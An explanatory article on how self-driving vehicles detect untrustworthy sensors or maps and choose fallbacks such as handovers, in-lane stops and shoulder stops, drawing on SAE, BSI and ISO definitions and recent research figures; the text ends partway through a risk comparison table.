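# Fallback behaviour in self-driving vehicles: stopping, handing over control and rerouting when sensors or maps cannot be trusted

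## What a fallback is and when a vehicle needs one

A self-driving vehicle relies on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Sometimes the ADS cannot continue driving normally, for example because a sensor has failed or the road no longer matches the map. The fallback is the response to this, by either a person or the ADS itself. Passengers may barely notice it in mild cases, but in bad ones it leaves the car stopped in a live traffic lane.

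Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway in heavy rain, with the automated driving system (ADS) engaged and the person in the driver's seat reading a magazine. The ADS is performing the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. Then the forward lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to things ahead, stops returning usable data. The other sensors still work, so the ADS can keep driving, but less well, because it has less information about what is ahead.

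The simplest option is to brake to a halt in the lane. This requires very little sensing, but it leaves a stationary car on a fast road in bad visibility. The ADS could instead cross to the hard shoulder and stop there, if it can check that the lanes in between are clear. Either way, the car ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the car to that state is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

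But the car may not have to stop. The ADS could issue a transition demand, a request for the person with the magazine to take over driving. That person is the fallback user, someone on board who must be ready to drive when the request comes. Or the ADS could slow down, leave a longer gap to the car in front and come off at the next exit. Automated driving that continues under tighter limits is called degraded operation.

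A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so any human help has to come from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives advice or permission, for instance by confirming from the camera images that the shoulder is clear, while the automated driving system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Whether the rain alone should have triggered a fallback depends on the car's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its engineers designed the automated driving system (ADS) to work. An ADS designed only for dry weather should have started a fallback because of the rain, before the lidar had problems.

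### What the sensors and the map contribute

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their echoes. A pulse that bounces off a lorry 100 metres ahead returns in about two-thirds of a microsecond. Many such pulses every second build up a three-dimensional cloud of points showing the shape and position of nearby objects. Lidar works as well at night as by day, but rain and spray scatter the light, which weakens the real echoes and adds false ones.

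Radar does the same job with radio waves, which rain and fog weaken far less. It also measures directly how fast an object is approaching, from the shift in the echo's frequency. Its picture is coarse, so an ordinary automotive radar can have trouble telling a stopped car from a metal sign beside or above the road. Cameras capture details that radar misses, such as the colour of a traffic light, the text on a sign, brake lights and painted lane lines. However, software has to work out distance from the image, and low sun, darkness or a dirty lens can ruin the image.

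Satellite positioning gives the vehicle's location. An ordinary receiver may be off by several metres, and a motorway lane is only about three and a half metres wide, so the raw signal is not accurate enough to identify the car's lane. Correction services make the position much more accurate, except in tunnels, where there is no signal, and among tall buildings, which reflect it.

A high-definition map is a stored model of the road at the level of individual lanes, including edges, junctions, signals and speed limits. It extends the ADS's view beyond sensor range. For example, it may show that the hard shoulder ends beyond the next bend, before any sensor can detect this. Software can also match what the lidar or cameras detect against landmarks on the map, which locates the car far more precisely than satellites alone. Not every developer depends on such maps. They record the road as it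 was when it was surveyed, and the software cannot tell from the map alone whether the road has changed since.

The parts also depend on each other. If the motorway car uses lidar to match its surroundings to the map, losing the lidar weakens its forward view and also makes the ADS's estimate of the car's position less certain, even though the map is intact.

### Who performs the fallback

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), mostly known in the field as J3016, is the usual reference for these terms. It defines fallback as the response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably, or to an exit from its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. A human user responds by either taking over the dynamic driving task or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. An automated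 driving system (ADS) responds by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

Under this definition, a person has two choices, but the ADS can only stop. J3016 gives two examples that show the difference.

- In one, an ADS that drives in motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. It issues a request to the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers round the wreckage. The car never enters a minimal risk condition, because it doesn't need one.
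- In the other, a driverless vehicle working in a bounded city-centre area suffers a system failure. It switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance.

The traffic-jam system is at level 3 of SAE's six levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, and the city vehicle is at level 4. At both levels the ADS does all the driving within its ODD, but they differ in who must perform the fallback. At level 3 it is the fallback user, who need not watch the road but must be able to respond when alerted. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having to watch it. A level 3 ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after its request so that the person has time to respond. At level 4 the ADS must be able to perform the fallback alone, and anyone on board is a passenger. A level 4 car may still alert the person in the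 driver's seat that the motorway is about to end, but if that person is asleep, the car will stop by itself.

Some level 3 systems can park themselves when there is a clear shoulder alongside, but they remain level 3 because they cannot do it in every case that calls for it. The level therefore reflects what the designers are prepared to rely on the system to do. In favourable conditions, a level 3 car may do everything a level 4 car does.

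Definitions of fallback vary. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as the process that keeps the full driving task going after the automation ceases to operate, with a stop only if the trip cannot be completed. Slowing down and taking the next exit fits this definition better than SAE's, under which an ADS may enter a reduced-speed "limp-home mode", but on its way to a stop. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, the fallback user in the United Nations rules must be inside the vehicle, while SAE's equivalent, the "fallback-ready user", may be elsewhere.

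Sometimes nobody performs the fallback, for example because a level 3 user ignores the request or a total loss of power disables the ADS. For these cases the vehicle may have a failure mitigation strategy, SAE International's term for a controlled stop along whatever path the vehicle is already following. SAE keeps this separate from fallback because it is a function of the vehicle and begins after the ADS is disabled or the user has failed to respond. Both may leave a car in the lane with its hazard lights on, which looks the same to a driver coming up behind.

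### What sets a fallback off

One catalogue lists nearly 30 reasons for a fallback. Most of the reasoning about them needs only three kinds.

The first is a fault in the vehicle. SAE's sensing example is a radar failure in a level 3 car, which leaves the ADS unable to detect objects in its path reliably. The ADS asks the person to take over and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds while they get ready. A similar map fault would be a corrupted file that prevents the stretch containing the next junction from loading, even though the road is fine and every sensor works. Faults unrelated to sensing or maps, such as a burst tyre or a dead computing module, also require a fallback.

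Approaching an ODD limit is different, because everything on the car may be working. SAE International describes a level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by other means, such as using its digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it issues a request to the user. Only the duration differs, so in practice an ODD limit can depend on how long the ADS can drive without something it normally needs. A car can also reach a limit by nearing the last junction its map covers. This is about the easiest trigger to handle, because the limit is known minutes ahead, whereas a cloudburst comes without that much warning.

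A vehicle can also meet a situation its designers did not foresee, or foresaw only in general terms, while it is inside its ODD and nothing has broken. Two of SAE's examples of remote assistance illustrate this. In one, a level 4 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The sensors had measured the bag correctly, but the vehicle had not recognised what it was. In the other, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks. Its map presumably still shows the old lanes, and the vehicle cannot find a way through until a remote assistant supplies a new path.

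This last kind has no clear place in the formal definitions. SAE's definition lists two triggers, system failure and ODD exit, as does FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy that draws on an ISO technical specification. BSI adds mechanical breakdown and a human driver's failure to respond to a request, but not unforeseen events. The omission is understandable in a definition but worrying in practice, because an ADS that does not detect a problem will not start a fallback, and it is much harder to write a test for an event nobody thought of than for a failed radar or the edge of the map.

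The three kinds can be hard to tell apart, as the motorway car shows. If rain is scattering the laser light, the lidar still works but the car has reached the limit of the conditions it was designed for. If water has leaked into the housing, the lidar is broken. The two may look similar to the ADS at first, but the car might resume its trip once the rain passes, whereas a leak has to be repaired in a workshop.

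### The manoeuvre, the state and the word "minimal"

A fallback manoeuvre and the state it ends in can go wrong separately, though people often treat them as one thing. A car might cut across two lanes of traffic to reach a suitable shoulder, or brake smoothly to a halt on a level crossing. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) distinguishes the two, defining the condition as the stable, stopped state that follows a minimal risk manoeuvre.

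In the same entry's two examples, a car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and put on its hazard lights, while a low-speed shuttle in a town with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. Neither response would suit the other vehicle, because the shuttle is already moving slowly and cannot properly measure what is ahead, and a car that stopped dead on a motorway would be a hazard to everyone behind it.

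"Minimal" risk therefore means the lowest risk available, which may still be high. If, to use invented numbers, carrying on has a risk of 10, stopping in the lane 6 and stopping on the shoulder 1, the vehicle should stop on the shoulder. If it loses the sensors that would show whether the way to the shoulder is clear, trying to get there might carry a risk of 12. Stopping in the lane is then the best option, with a risk of 6. BSI's definition has moved closer to this meaning. The first version, in January 2020, described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, but since June of that year the definition has referred only to reducing the risk.

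Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022), compares two cars that stop in their lanes. The first hits a deer and loses critical sensors, so the ADS cannot tell whether it has a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping there may well be the best the ADS can do, and it can count as a minimal risk condition under J3016. The second car's driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, and no driver, human or automated, could have moved it. The first car could still roll and had a shoulder available, so the ADS is the reason it stopped in a poor place.

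Many such stops have happened on real roads. Fortune (2025) reported that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo robotaxis halted in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve round them. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* treats the episode as a reason to set a minimum standard for the term, part of a longer dispute over how safe a stop must be to qualify.

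The term is changing. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and those rules call the end state a "mitigated risk condition". A drafting proposal on file at UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate, since it means only that the risk has been reduced, but it doesn't specify where a car may stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft rules from that April, pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place.

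## How the vehicle detects that its sensors or map cannot be trusted

In a review of the field, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle reactively. The ADS switches to a backup behaviour once it has observed the fault or reliably inferred it. This kind of fallback works only if a monitor detects the fault, and an ADS needs several monitors because each one misses problems that another can catch.

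### Checking each sensor on its own

The most basic monitor only checks that data are arriving. Each sensor and software process numbers its messages and sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running. If a heartbeat is late or a message number is missing, the monitor reports a fault. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) describes such checks on two early research vehicles, as part of a design in which the results help determine how the vehicle drives. The check is fast and needs little computation, but it does not examine the content of the messages, so a lidar with mud across its window can pass by sending its data on time.

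*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-looking sensors, includes some that stop a sensor and others that spoil its data while it keeps running. Water that gets into a housing can short-circuit the sensor and stop its heartbeat signal. Dust on a camera's image sensor leaves dark spots in the picture while the camera runs normally. The catalogue also lists dark materials that reflect too little laser light for a lidar to register. The lidar is not broken and would pass a self-test, yet a black car may return so few echoes that the road looks emptier than it is.

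Software has to examine the images to detect the dust. A blockage detector looks for blur, lost contrast or patches that stay still while the scene moves, and it classifies the lens as, for example, clean, partly blocked or blocked. It may mistake a blank tunnel wall for a covered lens, or a thin film of dirt for a dull day. The camera monitor in *VALISENS* (2025), a multi-sensor driving system, was trained on reliability-test recordings, public driving data and physically induced faults. It covers bad weather, permanent imager defects and lenses blocked by dirt, ice or fogging.

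In the same study, an object detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 across three sensor conditions as the camera degraded. mAP runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects without reporting ones that aren't there. A car might reasonably drive on more slowly at 0.54, but hardly at 0.28, so a simple "dirty" or "clean" flag is too coarse.

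*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) combines two checks to detect lidar failure. A model that has learned how lidar data normally behave reconstructs the incoming data, and its error grows when the data become abnormal. A timer measures the age of the latest data. If the error stays high or the data are too old, the vehicle switches to positioning by radar. Dense smoke caused both kinds of failure. On one course, the data deteriorated and the lidar-based position drifted far off, which the reconstruction error revealed. In a round tunnel, the data became too old and the position stopped updating, which the timer detected. A frozen position is easy to overlook because it does not jump about or look noisy.

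### Comparing one sensor with another

Two sensors that measure the same thing can be checked against each other. The monitor divides the difference between their estimates by the spread expected from ordinary noise. A large result means something is wrong.

*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this type to road vehicles in Hong Kong. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, helps predict how far away each satellite should appear. The software rejects any satellite reading more than five standard deviations from the prediction. It rejected 6 of 20,457 readings on a fairly open route and 182 of 14,938 among tall buildings, where signals bounce off walls.

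Hu and colleagues point out that the test detects an inconsistency but does not identify which sensor caused it. A third sensor can settle the question, unless the same cause has misled two of the three. For example, heavy spray can hide a car from both the camera and the lidar, and a simple majority vote would then reject the radar's correct reading. Slow drift is also harder to detect than a sudden jump, because the prediction is based on past readings and drifts with them. Working sensors can also disagree, as when a radar fails to detect a cardboard box that the camera shows clearly.

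### Uncertain outputs and unfamiliar scenes

The software that identifies lanes and objects in camera images is usually a neural network, which can produce a plausible but wrong answer even when the image is clear. One kind of monitor uses the network's confidence in its answer, and another measures how unusual the scene is compared with the training data. Both produce a risk score for each moment.

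*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared several such monitors on LaneSegNet, a network that draws the lanes around a car from its camera images. The tests used 4,439 frames from the OpenLane-V2 dataset. A frame counted as a failure if the lanes drawn were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. Each monitor's score was the chance that it ranked a random failed frame as riskier than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

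- The best monitor of unfamiliarity, which measured how unusual the network's internal activity was, scored 0.729.
- A monitor trained on examples of failure, using the same sort of internal activity, reached 0.780.
- A monitor that used only the finished lanes, with features such as their length, curvature and confidence, reached 0.825. Adding the internal activity brought no measurable gain.

The results for a driving planner called VAD were similar, with scores of 0.868 using the planner's internals and 0.924 using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to be a weaker warning than an unusual output. But the test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames, and the ranking might change for scenes very different from those in the dataset.

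These scores are useful but not reliable enough to decide when a car should stop. When Advani and colleagues discarded the riskiest 20% of frames, about 33% of the remaining frames were still failures. Discarding 40% lowered this to about 23%. They also left out frames in which none of the drawn lanes matched a true one, which are arguably the worst failures. More broadly, according to Zheng and colleagues, engineers often have formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely mostly on testing for unfamiliar inputs.

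### Watching for the edge of the ODD

An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the limits the designers set. To detect rain, it can use a windscreen rain sensor, the wipers, weather reports or false echoes in the lidar data. To detect fog, it can estimate how far away the cameras can still pick out lane lines. It looks up the road type on the map. It then reports whether the car is inside its limits, close to one, or outside them.

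A vehicle can measure the cause of a sensor problem, such as the rainfall rate, or its effect, such as the distance at which the lidar still detects a car. Safety depends on the effect, and measuring it also detects problems caused by dirt, smoke and leaking seals. Knowing the cause helps the automated driving system (ADS) judge whether the problem will pass. Rain monitors fail mostly at the edges of a shower, where the weather report is too coarse and the on-board sensor reacts only once the car is in the rain.

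The road-type check has a different weakness, because it needs both the map and the car's position to be correct. If the position is off by the width of a verge, a car on a frontage road may look up the motorway beside it. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* that the quality of the position estimate could itself be one test of whether a car is inside its ODD.

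### How far off the position could be

To judge whether it can trust its position, the ADS needs to know how large the position error might be, which is harder than knowing the error's usual size. Engineers call the trustworthiness of a position its integrity. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, traces the methods for assessing integrity to aircraft landing systems, where rare large errors can be fatal. The protection level is a bound on the position error that holds with a stated, very high probability. The alert limit is the largest error the vehicle can tolerate for a given purpose. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the vehicle cannot use the position for that purpose.

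A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 3.6 − 1.9 = 1.7 metres to spare, or 0.85 metres on each side. The sideways alert limit is therefore 0.85 metres if nothing else uses up the margin. The car can calculate the protection level but not its true error, and four outcomes are possible.

| Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m | The ADS uses the position, correctly |
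| 1.2 m | 0.1 m | The ADS rejects the position, although it was good |
| 0.4 m | 0.6 m | The bound is false, but the car is still in its lane |
| 0.4 m | 1.0 m | The bound is false, the car is partly out of its lane, and no alarm sounds |

Reid and colleagues, then at Ford, calculated how rare positioning failures would have to be. Their target was 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, about a hundredth of the American rate at the time. They assumed that one failure in a hundred would cause a fatal crash and divided the allowed failures among the car's systems. This gave a limit of about one positioning failure per 100 million hours of driving.

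The alert limits then followed from the geometry. For the widest passenger vehicles, at 2.1 metres, the sideways limit was 0.72 metres on freeways and 0.33 metres on local streets, where lanes are narrower and bends sharper. Part of each limit has to cover errors in heading. If the estimated heading of a 4.9-metre car is off by 1.5 degrees, its nose is about 6 centimetres further to one side than estimated. Allowing for heading errors left 0.57 and 0.29 metres for position errors. If errors followed a bell curve, a failure rate that low would put the limit at about 5.7 standard deviations, so on a freeway the car would have to be within 0.20 metres of its estimated position 95% of the time.

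Later work started from these figures and kept many of them. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) keeps the limits of 0.72 and 0.33 metres for staying within a lane and adds looser limits for easier tasks. On a freeway, it allows 1.77 metres for knowing which lane the car is in and 3.57 metres for knowing which road. Its limits cover the combined error in position, heading and the map. In the 0.85-metre example, a lane line mapped 0.3 metres out of place would use up more than a third of the margin, even with no error from the car itself.

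Hu and colleagues' method calculates a protection level, which is a bound on the position error. It recalculates the position with each satellite left out in turn, then with pairs of satellites and whole satellite systems left out. If any omission moves the position too far, the software gives no protection level. Otherwise it sets the level wide enough to cover faults it might have missed. Using satellite ranges and an inertial sensor, the average horizontal protection level was 12.9 metres on an open route and 26.0 metres among tall buildings. The alert limit was 15 metres, which is too loose for lane keeping. The protection level stayed within this limit 87.7% of the time on the open route but only 20.8% in the city streets. A simpler bound that ignored satellite faults and lasting biases would have stayed within it 93.0% of the time on the open route.

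The true error never exceeded the protection level on either route, but the tests had too few independent readings to show that the system met its stated target failure rate of one in ten million. Satellite errors change slowly, so consecutive readings are similar. Hu and colleagues calculate that the 1,310 valid readings on the open route were equivalent to only about 24 independent ones for horizontal error. Across both routes, and for both horizontal and height errors, the data could rule out only failure rates above roughly 7% to 32%.

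To locate itself to within decimetres, a car relies on matching the landmarks it detects to those on its map, and it can match the wrong one. Two lamp posts ten metres apart look much alike to a lidar. Most methods pair a detected object with the nearest stored one, but *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* (2025) offers a different matching rule designed to bound the risk of a mismatch. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* also uses the brightness of the returned light, which can help to tell an aluminium pole from a pedestrian. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) adds the map's error to the vehicle's when calculating the bound.

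The check can have more than two outcomes. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes three states for positioning in road tunnels. The system is nominal while the calculated bound on position error is within the alert limit and all checks pass, and degraded when the bound grows too large. It goes to fallback when the bound is invalid, or when the timing or the identity of the tracked vehicle is in doubt. Under this proposal, a calculated bound is only a candidate until tests have shown how often it holds.

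### Noticing that the map is wrong

A map monitor compares the lanes, signs and barriers that the sensors detect with those stored in the map. It locates the car on the map, detects objects, matches them to stored ones, and lists whatever is left unmatched on either side. An unmatched crossing in the map may have been removed from the road, and an unmatched barrier detected by the sensors may be new. *Diff-Net* (2021) pointed out that a false detection early in this process soon becomes a false map change. It instead projected the stored map into the camera image and trained a single network to find the differences.

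A mismatch between the sensor data and the map doesn't show where the error lies, but its pattern can help. If every lane line appears 40 centimetres to the left of its mapped position, the car has probably misjudged its own position, because roadworks seldom shift every line on a street by the same amount. If one sign is missing and everything else matches, either the sign is gone or a lorry is hiding it, and a view from another angle may show which. If the lidar and the cameras both detect fifty metres of kerb that isn't on the map, the map is probably out of date.

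One error can also cause another, since an outdated map can make the car misjudge its position. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the car's position and looks for map changes at the same time. When it separated the outdated map elements from the rest, the average sideways position error fell from 0.163 to 0.125 metres.

The system developed by Du and colleagues detected road changes with modest accuracy. They tested whether it could tell if a pedestrian crossing had appeared or disappeared, using the TbV dataset, which has over 200 scenarios with real changes to the road. The system judged 48.9% of the changed cases and 66.0% of the unchanged cases correctly, against 40.0% and 68.2% for the method published with the dataset. It missed about half of the changes, although Du and colleagues describe it as particularly sensitive to them. Its average of 57.4% is not far above the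 50% expected from random guessing.

Because changes are rare, false alarms would far outnumber real detections. If one crossing in 1,000 has changed and these rates carry over to ordinary driving, a car that passes all 1,000 would raise about 340 false alarms and have roughly even odds of noticing the one real change.

This is why such systems accumulate evidence. At those rates, a single alarm makes a change only about 1.4 times as likely as before. Ten alarms from ten independent passes would multiply the odds by about 38, raising the probability from 0.1% to nearly 4%. That is still low, so the individual observations have to improve as well. The passes also have to be independent, which they are not if all ten cars meet the same parked lorry.

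*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) examines how many vehicles it takes to confirm traffic signs. When one car reports a change, a central server sends a "job request" for observations to every vehicle entering that area. The request stays open until confidence in the new map is high enough, and the server then distributes the map. The simulations used between 5 and 50 vehicles on a 1.2-kilometre stretch of real urban road with 33 signs. Each vehicle missed about 10% of signs and misread about 5%.

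The F1 score, which reaches 1 when the map contains every real sign and no false ones, rose from about 0.75 with 5 vehicles to about 0.95 with more than 25, though a separate comparison with 50 vehicles gave 0.91. Signs are easier to map than most road features, and the simulation had no lorries that hid a sign from every car at once. On a busy road, 25 vehicles may pass within a minute or two, but on a quiet one with few equipped cars it could take days.

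Maps can now be updated quickly once the data arrive. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoNavi, a Chinese map provider, moved from weekly to hourly updates across more than 360 cities. Quality scores exceeded 98% on the three automated mapping tasks, which included working out which roads connect inside a junction. These scores measure how well the software interprets road shapes supplied by earlier stages, not how many changes on the road it catches. *SceneEdited* (2025) stresses that detecting a change is not enough to correct the map, because the detected area is often too rough to redraw it from. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem.

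Even a map updated every hour can be too old to show cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago, and robotaxis have driven into closed freeway lanes. The first car to arrive has no reports from other cars in the fleet, so it must rely on its own sensors.

### Where to set the threshold

Nearly all these monitors produce a number, and someone has to set the threshold at which the ADS acts. A lower threshold catches more failures but also causes more needless fallbacks. In an example with invented detection rates, a real sensing failure occurs in 100 of one million minutes of driving.

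| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 99%, false alarm in 1% of good minutes | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| High: catches 90%, false alarm in 0.1% of good minutes | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 |

The car has a false alarm about every 100 minutes with the low threshold and about every 17 hours with the high one. The low threshold detects nine more failures but raises 9,000 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed failure does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a needless fallback. That may well be true if the fallback is a slight reduction in speed, but it probably isn't if the fallback is a stop in a motorway lane.

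A monitor can also wait for the signal to persist before raising an alarm, as the lidar smoke detector does by smoothing its error over time. This removes brief false alarms, such as those caused by a splash from a puddle, but at 100 km/h the car travels another 28 metres for every second the monitor waits. Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed faults while increasing the other, but a better monitor can reduce both.

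### Confident and wrong

A threshold cannot detect a failure if the score stays low throughout. In the last row of the protection-level table, for example, the car is partly out of its lane but the calculated bound is well below the threshold, so the ADS does not start a fallback and keeps driving at full speed.

Designs that make a system robust to sensor failure can also make the failure harder to detect. *ReSMap* (2026) describes a network that draws the lanes around a car from its cameras and from satellite images. When the researchers blanked out all seven cameras on the Argoverse 2 dataset, one version of the network still scored 46.9 mAP on a scale of 0 to 100, while a camera-only system fell to 0.2. This helps if a camera fails, but the satellite images were taken several years apart from the drives, and without cameras the network could not detect a barrier put up that morning. A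 monitor that checked only the finished lanes might miss the failure, so the cameras need a separate check.

A plausible wrong input can also do more damage than an absurd one. *NavMapFusion* (2025) tested a network that combines sensor data with an ordinary navigation map. The network scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 26.6% with the correct map, 20.1% with a map from a random spot, possibly nowhere near a road, and 17.8% with a map of another real driving location. Both wrong maps left it below the baseline system, MapDiffusion, which scored 22.4%. Including a small share of wrong maps in training raised the 17.8% score to 24.0%, but slightly lowered the score with the correct map.

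The main defence is to check one system against another that does not share its weakness. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) examined whether lane markings could provide such a check. The researchers edited lidar recordings to erase the markings or shift them by half a lane, then fed the recordings to two lidar positioning programs, from Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Autoware's positions did not change, and the researchers concluded that such programs largely ignore markings and rely on buildings, roadside layout and signs. Lane detection by camera therefore provides separate evidence of the car's position. If the lidar puts the car in the middle of its lane but the camera shows a line passing under the wheels, one of them must be wrong.

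This check needs visible lane markings, and it can miss an error of exactly one lane because the camera still shows the car centred between two lines. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the check is. If a monitor misses one failure in 100 and a fully independent check also misses one in 100, together they miss only one in 10,000. But if a fifth of the monitor's misses come from something that also defeats the check, such as low sun or an error in a map they share, together they miss at least one in 500. The check is also useful only if the ADS acts on a disagreement even when its main system reports full confidence, and doing so brings back some of the needless fallbacks.

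## How the vehicle chooses among fallbacks

Once a monitor has reported a problem, the ADS has to choose a response, and the best one depends on the situation as well as the fault. A car that loses the radar on its shoulder side can pull over fairly safely on an empty country road, but on a crowded motorway it might hit a vehicle it can no longer detect. The ADS therefore has to work out what the car can still do and for how long, which stopping places it can reach, whether a person is ready to drive, and how dangerous each end state would be.

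### What the car can still do

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) proposes a way to score the capabilities that remain after a fault. The method is designed for engineers deciding which parts a level 4 car needs, but the same reasoning applies on the road. Each sensor has a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to a capability, such as detecting vehicles. Two overlapping sensors with scores a and b have a combined score of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so sensors at 0.8 and 0.5 score 0.9 together. If the better one fails, the score drops to 0.5, or 56% of its original value.

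The car also needs computing, communication between its parts, power, and working brakes and steering. The weakest of these layers sets the score for the whole capability, since perfect sensing doesn't help a car that cannot steer. What the car has to do next determines which capabilities must meet a minimum score. Driving on in degraded operation requires more than stopping does, so a fault can prevent the car from continuing its trip but leave it still able to stop.

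Ferreira and Fallahi also check each direction separately. If a car detects vehicles well enough overall but has a gap along one side, it can keep to its lane but cannot safely cross the lane on that side. The scores in their case study are illustrative, and the formula that combines them does not produce a probability. Conditions that affect both sensors at once, such as blinding spray, need their own model.

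Some capabilities last only a short time. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the example of a car whose main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic and whose reserve power may run out before it reaches the side of the road. With 60 seconds of reserve power, a car at 80 km/h could cover 1.3 kilometres, but one averaging 10 km/h in a queue would cover only about 170 metres.

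If the ADS has classed its map as unreliable, it can rely only on stopping places that its sensors can confirm, and at motorway speed the vehicle may reach those within seconds.

A level 3 car can also ask the fallback user to drive. But someone who has been reading needs time to take over, and at 100 km/h the car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, perhaps past the last stretch of shoulder. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich et al., 2024) reports that people often question whether such a handover is practical, because today's perception systems may not detect far enough ahead to give a person that time. An ADS that issues a transition demand should therefore keep a stopping place within reach in case nobody responds.

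### Three kinds of stop

The international standard ISO 23793 classifies stops by where they end and how the car gets there. Its first part, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), covers the framework and the two types of stop that end in a traffic lane. A second part, which ISO registered as a project in August 2024, covers stops on the road shoulder.

| Type | Where the car ends up | Control required | Information required |
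|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Wherever braking in a straight line takes it | Braking | Very little |
| 2. In-lane stop | In the lane it was already in | Braking and steering | The position of the lane boundaries |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Outside the traffic lanes | Braking and steering, often with some power to keep moving | Where the shoulder is, whether it is free, and what is in any lanes between |

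A straight stop is the least demanding, but it works well only on a straight road. A car braking from 100 km/h at 4 metres per second squared needs about 96 metres to stop. If it travelled straight for that distance on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it would end up more than 4.5 metres off its original path, which is more than a lane width.

An in-lane stop avoids this as long as the ADS can locate the lane. The ADS usually uses painted lines, but ISO's definition of a lane boundary also includes crash barriers, magnetic markers and the car's position on a digital map. A car whose cameras have failed could therefore still use the map to stop in its lane, if its position estimate is reliable to within a few decimetres.

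The original proposal for the standard, in BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, listed five types, including separate ones for stopping in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane. The published classification is simpler and separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. It also includes rules for changing type partway, which a car might need if it lost another sensor on its way to the shoulder.

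ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, rather than as quickly as possible. The car may break traffic rules to do this, for instance by stopping where it is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically, so a false alarm can leave a working car stranded.

The standard doesn't cover the decision to start the manoeuvre because, according to ISO, too many different events can trigger one and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. The principles for choosing a type of manoeuvre are also general, so most of the decision is left to the manufacturer.

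### Adding up the risk

A shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but reaching it takes more driving. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), a guide for developers and regulators, describes how to rate the manoeuvre and the stopped state separately, then select the combination with the lowest overall risk, given the event that triggered the fallback. SafeMRX, a 2022 project led by the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, had already treated the two together.

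In its simplest form, the calculation is:

total risk = manoeuvre risk + (hazard per minute × minutes stopped)

Here "risk" means the chance of a crash that injures someone. The following numbers are invented and assume the car stays stopped for 30 minutes.

| Option | Manoeuvre risk | Hazard per minute | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00031 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.00008 |
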